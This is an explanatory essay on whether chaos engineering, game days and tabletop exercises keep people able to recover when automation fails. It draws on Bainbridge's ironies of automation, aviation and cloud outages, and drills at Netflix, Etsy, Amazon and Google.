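# Chaos engineering, game days and failure drills as ways to preserve recovery skill

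## What is recovery skill, and why does automation wear it away?

Failure drills are exercises in which an organization causes, stages or imagines a breakdown to practise coping with it. They matter most where a machine does the daily work and people step in only when it fails. Those people need recovery skill, which is the ability to notice that an automated system has failed, work out why, and restore or take over its function. Skills fade without use, which psychologists call skill decay, and an automated system that runs well gives people few chances to use theirs.

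Drills take several forms. Fault injection means deliberately causing a failure, such as a stopped server or a delayed reply, to see how a system responds. Chaos engineering does this as a controlled experiment, often on a live service. In a game day, a team responds at a scheduled time to a failure that colleagues have staged or caused. In a tabletop exercise, participants say what they would do in an imagined failure, without touching the system. In manual operation, people temporarily do the machine's usual work by hand, as when airline pilots switch off the autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Exercise Descriptions* lists practising and maintaining current skills among the common uses of a drill. It is less settled whether drills can do this for people who otherwise spend their days watching a machine.

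### Taking over from a failed machine

On 7 October 2008, the autopilot disconnected on Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. *In-flight upset* (2008), the preliminary report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes the next few minutes. The captain took manual control with the sidestick, the small lever that steers an Airbus, and tried without lasting success to re-engage an autopilot. False stall and overspeed warnings sounded, and the speed and altitude readings on the captain's display fluctuated. Two minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the nose pitched down abruptly and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The captain pulled back on the sidestick within about a second. This seemed to have no effect at first, but then the aircraft responded and the captain climbed back to 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes later the nose dropped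 again, though not as far.

Nobody on board learned during the flight what had gone wrong. The crew reached the airline's maintenance engineers in Sydney by satellite phone, but the engineers could only confirm the faults over a data link, not explain them. ATSB's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), found that one of three units that supply the aircraft's speed, altitude and attitude had been sending bursts of false data, and the flight control computers had responded by pushing the nose down. Investigators knew of no other such case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. The upset injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The aircraft landed at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia, about 50 minutes after the first dive, and ATSB judged the crew's responses timely and appropriate.

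Recovery of this kind involves noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting. A warning that the autopilot had disconnected helped the crew notice trouble, but they had to pick out the real problem from a stream of false alarms. Their diagnosis was partial. The captain concluded that the display in front of him was unreliable, turned to the standby instruments and the first officer's display, and later saw that the automatic trim, which holds the nose steady, had stopped working. The crew decided to land as soon as possible because they could not rule out another dive and knew that people in the cabin were injured. The captain stopped both dives, trimmed by hand, disconnected the automatic thrust and flew manually to the runway.

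These parts did not come in order, because the captain had to act before anybody understood the fault. A rough diagnosis of which instruments to believe was enough. We cannot conclude that practice at hand flying saved the aircraft. The captain had 13,592 flying hours, including 2,453 on the A330, but these totals do not separate hours at the controls from hours spent watching the autopilot.

The same four parts appear in software operations, usually at a slower pace. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a cloud outage that began at 11:48 one night in October 2025. A timing fault in an automatic system emptied the address record of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on, and left the automation unable to repair the damage. Connections failed at once, and the company immediately called in its engineers. They needed 50 minutes to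 trace the problem to the address records and almost two hours more to restore them.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short and much-cited paper on industrial process control, examines why people in this position may be badly prepared for it. It starts from the way designers divide the work. A designer who regards human operators as unreliable automates whatever he can specify and leaves them the tasks that he "cannot think how to automate". These tasks are an arbitrary collection, usually watching the machine and taking over when conditions become abnormal, so the operator still handles the hardest cases but no longer the routine ones.

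Handling the routine cases, however, was how operators practised. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while a novice overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills, particularly fine timing, deteriorate when people do not use them, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may have become a novice again. Clumsy control also makes diagnosis harder, because when the process responds oddly, a rusty operator cannot easily tell whether the cause is the plant or their own last action. People take over mainly when something is wrong, so they need more skill than average when they do.

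Knowledge also fades without practice. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching without such practice would leave much behind. Her most far-reaching worry was therefore about later generations of operators. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of 1983, which were "riding on their skills", but their successors would never have run the process by hand. Their problem would be never-skilling, a failure to acquire the skill in the first place because automation did the work from which people once learned it. A drill that refreshes a veteran's skill may do little for a successor who never had it.

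Bainbridge distinguished this long-term knowledge from an operator's sense of what the process is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that sense. An operator called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and must either act on minimal information or lose time looking around. In the talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*, Reed, an incident manager at the financial technology company Chime, describes the same difficulty among on-call software engineers. By the time they join an incident, automatic repairs may already have changed the system, so they have to work out what the automation did as well as what broke.

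Bainbridge thought that watching the machine more closely, the apparent remedy, was beyond human capacity. Vigilance studies going back to 1950 had shown that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the machine instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarms fail. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Automation in cars creates a similar problem. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a Macquarie University study in which drivers using automation overestimated their readiness to respond and recognised hazards more slowly than people driving for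 themselves.

Bainbridge preferred automatic shutdown to human takeover where shutting down is simple and cheap, and she thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that unfold within seconds. For cases in between, where people must keep a process stable, such as flying an aircraft, she recommended a short period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. She noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general problem-solving strategies as well as set responses. She called it perhaps the final irony that a very reliable plant may need the greatest investment in training, because its operators get less experience from their ordinary work than operators of a plant with frequent alarms.

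### The lumberjack effect

Bainbridge based her argument on earlier studies and knowledge of working plants, and did not quantify the losses she described. Later experimenters tested a related claim, that the more of a task a machine does, the better the results while it works and the worse the results when it fails. They called this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues write that their 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, pooled the results of 18 studies and found support for the effect.

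Each study compared at least two degrees of automation. A system ranked higher if it did more of a given stage of the work, or if it reached further along the sequence of gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The researchers then calculated rank correlations between the degree of automation and performance, where +1 means that performance always rose with automation and −1 that it always fell. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, across 16 studies, and −0.34 in the nine studies that had people resume the task by hand after a complete breakdown. Situation awareness, meaning people's grasp of what the system was doing, also tended to fall as automation increased, though the individual results were mixed.

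The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies where the automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it, with figures of +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 should be treated with caution because only two of the six studies appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. It does fit with *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids for a supervisory task and observed that difficulty in returning to manual work emerged with the most highly automated one.

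The meta-analysis uses rank correlations, which show the direction of an effect but not its size, so a manager cannot use it to estimate how much worse a takeover will go. All but four of the studies used students as participants. In these experiments, the automation failed after a period of reliable running, and the participants had recently practised the task, so they had probably lost track of the current situation rather than forgotten how to do the task. The lumberjack results therefore provide little evidence about Bainbridge's worry, which concerns skills that have gone unused for months or years.

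Researchers dispute whether the effect holds for professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, had licensed crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator with varying amounts of automation. Situation awareness rose with automation, and performance in failures did not get worse. Wickens and colleagues replied that the crews faced a faulty valve in the plant while the computerized procedure system kept working, and that working automation might well help people manage a fault. They also questioned the awareness measure, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important but not what the readings were, and suspected that the study had too few crews to detect a difference. They conceded that their own meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and called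 the question open. The objection about the valve seems the strongest. It also applies to drills, because an exercise in which the plant fails but the automation keeps working gives no practice in coping with the loss of the automation.

### What a drill may preserve

A successful drill can preserve the technical system's ability to absorb faults, an individual's skill, or the organization's capacity to respond. That capacity includes enough staff, access rights, the authority to act and up-to-date instructions. This division applies to recovery in general and is much like the one in *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which describes events that train personnel, exercise plans and test systems.

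*Lights Out, Systems On* (2026) describes how Meta, the owner of Facebook, tests whether its data centers can withstand a sudden loss of power without notice. These tests target the technical system. If the services keep running, the test has shown something about their design, but not that the engineers could restore them by hand. Arguably, the more smoothly the system absorbs the fault, the less practice anyone gets, so Bainbridge's problem recurs within the exercise itself.

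An outage at the same company on 4 October 2021 illustrates the difference between skill and organizational capacity. According to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), commands issued during routine maintenance cut the traffic between data centers and brought the company's services down for about six hours. Facebook (2021) said its "storm" drills, in which staff take a service, a data center or a whole region offline, gave them the experience to bring everything back without overloading the electrical systems. This is the company's own judgement, with no undrilled team for comparison, but it is plausible that practised skill helped. Engineers could not use that skill until they reached the machines. Engadget reported that the failure had also disabled many of their internal tools, and that staff sent to the data centers met physical safeguards designed to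 keep people out.

Instructions can also be missing. In the 2025 Amazon outage, restoring the database exposed a second failure. The system that manages the company's physical servers had such a large backlog of work that it could make no progress, and AWS acknowledges that it had no established recovery procedure for this. The engineers tried several remedies before they limited the incoming work and began restarting machines selectively, nearly two hours after the database had come back. The system took another hour and a quarter to recover. A team trained only to follow written steps would have had no steps to follow, but these engineers had the access and understanding to improvise.

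Success at one of these things is therefore weak evidence of success at the others. A tabletop exercise may reveal that nobody on the night shift has the right password without giving anyone practice at the work that requires it. A pilot can fly well by hand and still lack a usable procedure for a fault that the manufacturer didn't foresee. To find out whether people can still take over, an organization has to observe how soon they notice a fault, how long they take to diagnose it, what they decide and whether their actions work, none of which is measured by a service's uptime during a test.

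## How does chaos engineering work, and does it train people or only machines?

Chaos engineers judge an experiment mainly by whether the service keeps working, because of the problem they first had to solve. Netflix, the video streaming company, had moved its software from its own data center to servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). According to Netflix engineers quoted in Cameron's *Chaos Engineering*, an article for the IEEE Computer Society, the rented servers were ordinary machines in large numbers, so they disappeared more often and left engineers "scrambling in the middle of the night to restore the service".

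### From Chaos Monkey to Chaos Kong

Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down live servers at random. *The Best Way to Avoid Failure Is to Fail Constantly* (Tsai, 2010) quotes Netflix's John Ciancutti, who said it was one of the first systems the company built on Amazon's cloud. Ariel Tseitlin, then Netflix's director of cloud solutions, explained in ACM Queue in 2013 that once an hour the program looked up which services were running and used a random draw to choose which servers to terminate. Teams could change the odds for their own service or opt out.

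Chaos Monkey ran only in working hours, when engineers were there to deal with the consequences. It once shut down a server whose network settings somebody had patched by hand. Amazon supplied a replacement without the patches, which caused an incident. The server would probably have failed eventually, perhaps at night, and nobody would have known about the patches then either.

Engineers learned from such incidents to build services that could keep running after losing any one server. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) reports that everyone at Netflix came to design for this routinely. The team then moved on to larger failures. Chaos Gorilla took out an availability zone, one of the data centers that make up an Amazon region, and Chaos Kong simulated the loss of a whole region. Netflix cannot switch off an Amazon region, so its engineers redirected that region's customers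 to other regions as if it had failed, and checked that the total number of videos starting each second followed its usual pattern. They did this about once a month.

Partial failures were harder to stage. A tool called Latency Monkey delayed messages between services, but Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalls that it was too dangerous to use. Netflix then built a fault-injection system that could fail or delay chosen requests, even those of a single customer's account, without affecting others. This precision later made controlled experiments possible.

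Basiri and colleagues gave the practice its name and a definition: experimenting on a distributed system, meaning software spread over many machines, "to build confidence in its capability to withstand turbulent conditions in production". Production is the live service that customers use. They set out four principles:

- Build a hypothesis around the steady state, a measurable sign that the service is working normally.
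- Vary real-world events, such as crashed servers, slow replies and surges in traffic.
- Run experiments in production.
- Automate experiments to run continuously.

The Netflix team justified the third principle by arguing that no test environment could reproduce the company's whole system, and that many failures arise only when services interact. In one of their examples, an overloaded server responds more and more slowly, and a second service stores its unanswered requests in memory until it runs out and fails, though each program might pass its own tests. The fourth principle exists because Netflix engineers altered the live system hundreds of times a day, so a result from last month might no longer hold. *Chaos Engineering*, an O'Reilly book by members of the Netflix team, adds a fifth principle, to minimize the "blast radius", the share of users or systems that an experiment could harm.

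### One experiment from start to finish

Netflix's Chaos Automation Platform (ChAP) applies these principles routinely. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with the bookmarks service, which records where a viewer stopped watching. Viewers can do without this service, so if it fails, the application should start each video from the beginning. Engineers cannot assume the application will do so, because the code that handles the failure rarely runs.

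The engineer first picks a measure of the system's steady state. Netflix uses successful video starts per second, because customers come to watch videos and the number rises and falls predictably over the day. Processor load would be a worse measure because it can jump without any customer noticing. The engineer then hypothesizes that customers whose bookmarks fail will start as many videos as customers whose bookmarks work.

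ChAP randomly assigns 1% of users to an experimental group and another 1% to a control group. It creates two small copies of the service that calls bookmarks and sends each group's requests to its own copy. In one example, the original service has 180 servers and each copy has two. Every call to bookmarks returns an error in the experimental group. The control group has its own copy so that this fault is the only difference between the groups. Concentrating the failures on a few servers also shows whether those servers can cope with them, and if they can't, only users in the experiment should be affected. In an earlier description, *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2017), an engineer diverts 0.3% of traffic for 30 minutes, split evenly between the groups.

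Several limits contain the damage. Experiments run from 9 to 5 on weekdays, and together they may affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any region. None may run while engineers are moving traffic away from a troubled region. ChAP also stops an experiment automatically if it harms customers too much. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data is about five minutes old, which is too late for this, so ChAP uses a separate feed that counts video starts every second.

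These limits do not always work. The O'Reilly book reports that some experiments affected more users than intended because of cascading failures, and the team had to make an emergency stop. It also notes that the 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of a backup power source.

An experiment gives engineers more confidence in the service if it finds no difference, and something to fix if it does. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) describes an experiment on Subscriber, a service that helps manage and authenticate users. Engineers delayed its traffic to a data store by 30 milliseconds, first for 20% of the traffic and then for 50%. At 50%, video starts diverged from those in the control group. The engineers identified several changes, such as cutting the number of simultaneous tasks in a service that depended on Subscriber, and later experiments confirmed that Subscriber had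 become more robust.

### How large a gap counts?

Two groups will never start exactly the same number of videos, so engineers need to know how large a gap chance could produce. Suppose, with invented figures, that over ten minutes the control group starts 10,000 videos and an experimental group of equal size starts 9,400. A simple way to judge the gap is to treat the starts as independent events that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of this kind. The variance of a Poisson count equals its expected value, and the variance of a difference between two independent counts is the sum of their variances. The standard error, or typical size of a chance gap, is therefore about the square root of the two counts added together:

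600 / √(10,000 + 9,400) ≈ 600 / 139 ≈ 4.3

The gap is about 4.3 standard errors. If the fault made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would turn up roughly once in 60,000 experiments. After only one minute at the same rates, the counts would be 1,000 and 940:

60 / √(1,000 + 940) ≈ 60 / 44 ≈ 1.4

Chance would produce a gap of that size about once in six experiments. The fault has cut video starts by 6% in both cases, but the first minute has too little data to show it. The ratio grows with the square root of the number of starts, so an engineer can strengthen the signal by running the experiment for longer or including more users, though both expose more customers to the fault. Detecting a drop of 0.6% with the same confidence would take about a hundred times as many starts. According to Hochstein, injecting too much makes customers suffer unnecessarily, while injecting too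 little leaves engineers unable to tell whether there is a vulnerability.

The Poisson model also understates how much real counts vary, because a frustrated viewer may press play several times, so starts are not fully independent. If the true variance were four times as large, the 4.3 would shrink to about 2.2. Netflix's final analysis uses statistical tests that do not assume a particular distribution, while the automatic stop relies on a cruder check. Basiri and colleagues found error counts especially misleading, since one device failing repeatedly could make a whole group look unhealthy. They had to raise the error threshold for stopping substantially.

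Averages hide problems too. If video fails completely on a rare brand of television, the total number of starts will barely change. The team could have included more of those televisions in its experiments but was reluctant to expose a larger share of their owners to harm.

### Does it make services more reliable?

Netflix's example was an outage on 20 September 2015. DynamoDB, the same Amazon database that failed in 2025, had trouble in one region and brought down more than 20 other Amazon services. Some of the internet's largest sites were intermittently unavailable over six to eight hours. Netflix had what it called a brief blip, and credited its Chaos Kong exercises, which had exposed weaknesses in moving traffic between regions early enough to fix them. *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule* (Cameron, 2018) puts the interruption at a few minutes.

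The exercises don't fully explain how Netflix escaped the outage. Netflix ran its software in several regions, whereas Cameron notes that the film database IMDb used one availability zone and the home-device maker Nest used several zones in a single region. A company confined to the failing region had nowhere to send its customers, however often it had practised. The most reasonable reading is that duplicate regions made the escape possible and rehearsal made it likely to work. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a company that had the same duplication but no rehearsals, and nobody has made one.

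A year earlier, Amazon had restarted around 10% of its cloud servers for an emergency update. According to Computerworld's *How Netflix survived Amazon EC2 reboot*, Christos Kalantzis, who managed cloud database engineering at Netflix, "felt ill" when he saw how many database servers were on the list to be restarted. The company's own account, *How Netflix Handled the AWS Reboot*, describes engineers on high alert, weighing options and watching closely while the systems coped extremely well. The episode is better evidence of Netflix's resilient systems than of its engineers' recovery skill, because the engineers had advance notice and little to repair.

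Basiri and colleagues report several cases in which ChAP revealed that engineers had set time limits wrongly, or that a service mattered more to the business than its owners had thought. They do not give outage rates from before and after ChAP was introduced. A passed test can cover only a narrow kind of failure. One experiment made a service return errors, and the rest of the system coped. Netflix later had an incident when none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find it.

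The practice is hard to value financially for the same reason. The Netflix engineers in Cameron's account weighed the cost of a four-person team and the harm that experiments cause against the outages that the experiments prevent. The team's cost is easy to look up, but the benefit depends on an estimate of outages that never happened.

*Chaos Engineering* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2024) reviews 96 sources from January 2016 to April 2024, 49 of them academic and 47 "grey" literature such as company blogs and white papers. It collects the measures these sources proposed for judging chaos engineering. Most describe the technical system, such as response time, the percentage of requests that succeed during a fault, or how often automatic recovery works. The review cites only four sources for effectiveness, which it defines as whether the tests produce meaningful insights.

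Two of the measures, the time to detect a fault and the average time to repair it, come closer to measuring recovery skill. People often do this work, but both times also fall when a machine takes over. A company could halve its average repair time while its engineers became less able to repair faults themselves. The review also reports that chaos engineering encourages teams to share knowledge, because developers, operators and security staff plan experiments together and discuss the results. This benefit is plausible, but the review relies on other writers' reports and did not test whether anybody learned more.

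*Chaos Engineering in the Wild* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub, where programmers publish and share code, for projects that used any of ten chaos engineering tools. The researchers checked 5,410 candidates and kept 1,275. Three tools, including Chaos Monkey, accounted for 69% of these. Of the 2,410 fault settings in the projects, 45% caused network faults, 30% stopped servers, and under 3% caused faults inside the application itself. About 23% of the projects existed for teaching or learning, so some people do use the tools to study. Published code does not show whether those people became better at handling an outage or whether a company's service became more reliable, and the researchers acknowledge that it cannot show operational outcomes.

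The third study doesn't measure efficacy, although the word is in its subtitle. In *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) asked which ideas matter to practitioners of DevOps, the style of work in which the people who write software also run it. They gathered 450 search results, removed duplicates to leave 181, and selected 50 articles published between 2019 and 2024. They extracted ten concepts from these articles and discussed them in two industrial workshops. The researchers classified only two of the ten as concerning people, and one of those is about containing an experiment's impact. Of the 50 articles, 32 came from the websites of companies that sell chaos engineering tools, which are a reasonable source on how to use the tools but a poor one on whether they work.

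None of the three studies measured human skill. They didn't time engineers diagnosing an unfamiliar fault, or compare engineers who had run chaos experiments with engineers who had not. The evidence shows that chaos experiments find real weaknesses and makes it plausible that fixing them prevents outages, but claims about the effect on people still rest on argument.

### Who gets the practice?

Netflix (2011) explained Chaos Monkey by comparing it to preparing for a flat tyre. A driver may have a spare but not know whether it is inflated, whether the tools are in the car, or whether they remember how to change a wheel. Puncturing a tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon would answer all three questions. High Scalability's *Netflix*, a blog post about the same tool, compares it to the drills of soldiers and firefighters. Both comparisons suggest that people keep a skill by repeating it.

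Netflix, however, wanted its engineers to learn from each failure and build automatic recovery, so that when a server failed at 3 am on a Sunday "we won't even notice". In the comparison, they were designing a car that changes its own tyres. They were trying to make repeated practice unnecessary rather than to get better through it, as firefighters do.

At first, Chaos Monkey gave people demanding practice. When a server stopped without warning, the engineers responsible had to notice, find out why their service had failed, decide what to do and restore it. Tseitlin stressed in ACM Queue that every Netflix engineer was also an operator of the service. The person who wrote the code got the call at night and could respond by changing the design. After each failure, engineers could also ask how to detect the next one sooner.

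This mainly preserved engineers' skill in design. Once they had built automatic recovery, a new server replaced any that stopped, and nobody had to do anything. Hochstein remembers arriving at Netflix after Chaos Monkey had already exposed the weaknesses of this type. Running it was still worthwhile because new services had to withstand it too. But an engineer who joined later would see a system that recovered smoothly and might never restore a service by hand after losing a server. Automatic recovery ended the miserable night-time repairs that had also given engineers practice.

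Bainbridge's problem also arises when the automated task is recovery itself. Tseitlin observed that once the loss of a single server no longer mattered, "a new class of failures emerges". Servers might keep running but answer slowly or return errors only some of the time, and such faults are harder to detect and survive. Engineers may lose skill when the easier failures disappear, but this is an inference from research on other kinds of automation. Nobody appears to have measured it among software engineers who work with chaos experiments. Customers are clearly better off with a service that survives a lost server, and few would want to make it fragile again to train engineers.

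The experiments have also become more automatic. Netflix originally expected teams to design and run their own experiments on ChAP, but few did, even after the central team worked with them directly. Basiri and colleagues summed up the lesson as "Even if you build it, they might not come". The central team then wrote Monocle, a program that examines how services depend on one another, ranks the possible experiments and runs those it classes as safe. The O'Reilly book argues that experiments will not happen unless they are automatic, and that engineers should not have to give up development time to run them by hand. Cameron's account advises champions of the practice to "begin to remove" themselves "from the equation" once teams understand it.

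Defenders of chaos engineering reasonably reply that engineers learn by designing experiments and explaining surprising results. To write a hypothesis about the bookmarks service, an engineer has to know which services call it, what they do when it fails and what customers would notice. Hochstein lists experimental design as a separate skill, and stresses that a person must still confirm that an apparent weakness is real and explain it to the service's owners. Preparing experiments can also teach engineers something. When Monocle gathered every service's settings in one view, engineers could see, without running an experiment, that some time limits contradicted each other.

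One of Basiri and colleagues' examples shows what an engineer might learn from a surprise. They delayed the replies to one type of request by about 900 milliseconds. The program making the requests had a fixed number of workers, and soon all of them were waiting for replies. New requests then failed immediately, and for a while the program stopped sending them and served a default response instead. The fix was to make the workers give up sooner. An engineer who has traced that chain knows how a slow service can look like a broken one, and might recognize the pattern in a real outage. The book similarly argues that symptoms seen in an experiment can later help people work backwards to a cause.

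An experimenter chooses a fault and looks for its effects, whereas someone answering an alarm sees the effects and has to search for the fault, often with customers waiting. Experiments therefore build knowledge of the system, which helps diagnosis, but give less practice in noticing trouble or deciding under pressure. Engineers at Netflix did learn to sense when the graph of video starts looked wrong, which Basiri and colleagues attribute to looking at it every day. A company that leaves the watching to software could lose that skill.

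Who explains a failure also affects who learns from it. Netflix built ChAP over about three years with a team of one to four engineers. When Monocle's automatic experiments flagged a problem, a member of that central team had to check it, work that Basiri and colleagues call "time-consuming and tedious". Those few people presumably learned a great deal about how Netflix fails. The owner of the affected service received a finding and perhaps a recommended fix, which is useful but closer to reading about an incident than to handling one. The team has said it wants to automate that analysis too, which would give even its own members less practice.

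Some advocates of chaos engineering never expected people to understand the whole system. Rosenthal (2017), in *Principles of Chaos Engineering*, argued that large systems had grown beyond what individuals could navigate, and that the emphasis on automation had left gaps in understanding. Chaos engineering is a way to gain confidence despite those gaps. Netflix went further and wrote that one need not "even understand the system" to see Chaos Monkey making it more resilient. This is a strength for reliability but a concern for recovery skill, because confidence that a system will survive known faults is of little help to someone who has to repair it after an unknown one.

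An organization can, however, direct experiments at its people. The O'Reilly book counts the humans who maintain a system as part of it. For example, if a company's engineers coordinate through a chat application, an experiment could test whether those on call know the backup plan when the application fails during an outage. The book's model of a mature programme also includes chaos experiments in the training of new engineers, which might help those who never ran the system before it could repair itself. But at the model's most sophisticated level, software designs, runs and stops the experiments, so new engineers would learn little unless somebody deliberately left part of the work to them. An exercise meant to show how people respond is a game day, and *What is Chaos Engineering?* (Meiklejohn, 2022) uses that purpose to distinguish game days from Netflix's method.

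## How do game days and disaster exercises train the people who respond?

People responding to an outage have to find the fault, but they also have to get into the affected system, reach the right colleagues and decide what to do. Game days and disaster exercises let them practice these tasks, though the exercises vary widely in realism.

### From conversation to live failure

A tabletop exercise is the least realistic form and the easiest to organize. As Skryabina, Betts and colleagues explain in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), a study of British health workers, it usually puts little pressure on participants and can skip ahead in time to cover more of an emergency. It suits new plans because people from several organizations can learn what the others expect to do, but they don't have to log in to systems, find phone numbers or act before time runs out.

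*Accelerating SREs to On-Call and Beyond* describes a role play called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which Google's site reliability engineers (SREs), who keep the company's services running, search for the cause of a simulated failure. A game master picks two team members to act as the engineers on call and announces an alarm. The two engineers say what they would check or change, and the game master tells them what they would see. The game master may also play a colleague from another team, or ask how they would stop the company losing money in the meantime. The exercise lasts 30 to 60 minutes, and the rest of the team watches.

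The scenario may come from an old outage that veterans have forgotten and newcomers never saw, so the game can address both skill decay and never-skilling. The game also gives practice in working back from symptoms to a cause, which chaos experiments seldom do. But the players get their information from a helpful colleague who keeps them from following false leads. Their turns are also infrequent. In a team of ten that plays every week, each person would have a turn about once every five weeks.

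A simulated incident lets people practice with the real tools. A Google team may take a copy of its service, send customers elsewhere and feed the copy artificial traffic. Senior engineers then break it in ways they have seen before, such as a wrong setting or a program that gradually uses up its memory, and new engineers find and repair the fault. The team behind Google's search engine damages a copy of its system every quarter, after asking participants to predict what will happen. In similar health service exercises, staff run their real coordination centers in real time for imaginary casualties.

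In a live exercise, the organization disrupts the working system. This gives the most realistic practice, but mistakes can hurt customers. Krishnan (2012) reports in *Weathering the Unexpected* that Google's company-wide exercises have caused accidental outages and sometimes cost the company revenue. Cost and risk limit how often people get such practice. According to Skryabina and colleagues, English hospitals had to hold a tabletop exercise every year but a major live exercise only every three years.

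Google tells its teams that role play cannot fully prepare an engineer for being on call, and that real outages always teach more than imagined ones. New engineers there also receive copies of real alarms and watch an experienced colleague respond. This shadowing works only while outages keep happening and people, rather than software, deal with them.

### One game day from start to finish

Etsy, an online marketplace, held a game day for a new payment system in 2012. Allspaw, the executive in charge of the company's technical operations, describes it in *Fault Injection in Production*. The engineers listed plausible failures, including a server losing power, a corrupted database and a lost connection to an outside company. They wrote down how the system should behave in each case and which logs, graphs and alerts would confirm it. Then they built the necessary protections and tested them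 away from customers.

The exercise took place on the live system. The engineers corrupted only one of a pair of databases so that the other could keep serving customers. Support and product staff stood by to help with communication. The team worked through the scenarios, timing each recovery and checking for lost data.

In one scenario, engineers cut off an outside service that checked payments for fraud, both by closing the connection and by leaving it open without a reply. Payments were meant to go through without the check, and they did, but only after 60 seconds. Nobody had set a time limit for this service, so the system used a long default, and real customers had to wait. Restoring the corrupted database also took longer than expected, which left the payment system running at reduced capacity, though no data was lost. The engineers added both problems to their repair list.

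An exercise on a live system also needs people who can stop it. At Google, a group from several technical teams reviews every test beforehand, and each test needs a plan for undoing it. Google may excuse services that are known to be unable to survive a test, but it counts them as having failed. During the exercise, experts in a command center monitor all the tests and reverse any that go wrong. Google also labels alarms from the drill so that engineers do not neglect a real outage.

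The review afterwards can take longer than the exercise. Google asks participants to report everything they find broken, including procedures. Krishnan has said that organizers spend a couple of weeks sorting about a thousand problems, and that teams eventually resolve 80% to 85% of them. Google then repeats the tests to check the repairs.

It is less clear how much recovery skill the people at Etsy practised. Like engineers running a chaos experiment, they had chosen the faults themselves, so they did not have to notice or diagnose them. Allspaw told Etsy's executives that avoiding failure would lead to "stale recovery skills", but he also wrote that game days are not meant to reveal how teams cope with time pressure and disorienting, escalating events. He had already written on his blog, Kitchen Soap (2011), that such drills don't really exercise the mental load of a real failure. These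 views are compatible because a team that restores a database during a game day still learns whether its procedure works and how long it takes.

### What Amazon and Google found

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter, created GameDay at Amazon in the early 2000s. USENIX's *GameDay*, a report of his talk, describes large-scale fault injection across critical systems and the parallels he drew with firefighting. Robbins told staff a few months ahead that they would lose a data center, but not which one or exactly when. Teams used the time to remove weaknesses. His group then switched off a real facility and left people to follow their normal procedures. For one exercise, the group scripted a fire to the minute and, posing as facilities workers, phoned operations staff to report its progress.

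These shutdowns sometimes disabled the monitoring tools that should have alerted staff, or the management systems they needed to recover. Robbins also wanted the drills to be realistic enough to expose the private machines that some administrators kept for emergencies. An administrator with such a machine may be very good at restoring a service, but the company can't rely on a method that only one person knows about.

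Google's engineers started their Disaster Recovery Testing programme, DiRT, in 2006 with role play, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. By 2012 it had become a yearly exercise that ran around the clock for three or four days and involved hundreds of engineers. Organizers kept key staff, experts and leaders out to see whether others could manage without them. In some tests, a whole team became unreachable for 72 hours. Krishnan has said that people showed signs of exhaustion by then. Organizers considered this an important part of the test because staff may be unable to hand over their work in a real emergency.

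One DiRT exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, by shutting down a data center and disconnecting the offices. Some teams had moved services to their own workstations to avoid the data center failure, and lost those services when the offices went offline. The failure also disrupted the system that checks logins, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over the on-call work, but staff could not redirect the alarms because the system for doing so had also failed. A tool for approving business requests moved successfully to another site, but everyone who could approve the requests or name substitute approvers was in Mountain View.

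During a simulated power cut at a Google data center, staff needed a large amount of diesel for the generators and could not reach their usual approvers. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where to find it. One employee offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card.

Written instructions also go out of date. In a fictionalized account of DiRT that accompanies Krishnan's article, Google engineer Tom Limoncelli describes an engineer following the team's instructions to restore a database from a backup. One command no longer works as written, and the database has outgrown the space set aside for it. The engineer can solve both problems calmly on a quiet day and report them for repair. Without the exercise, someone would have discovered them while restoring real customer data at night.

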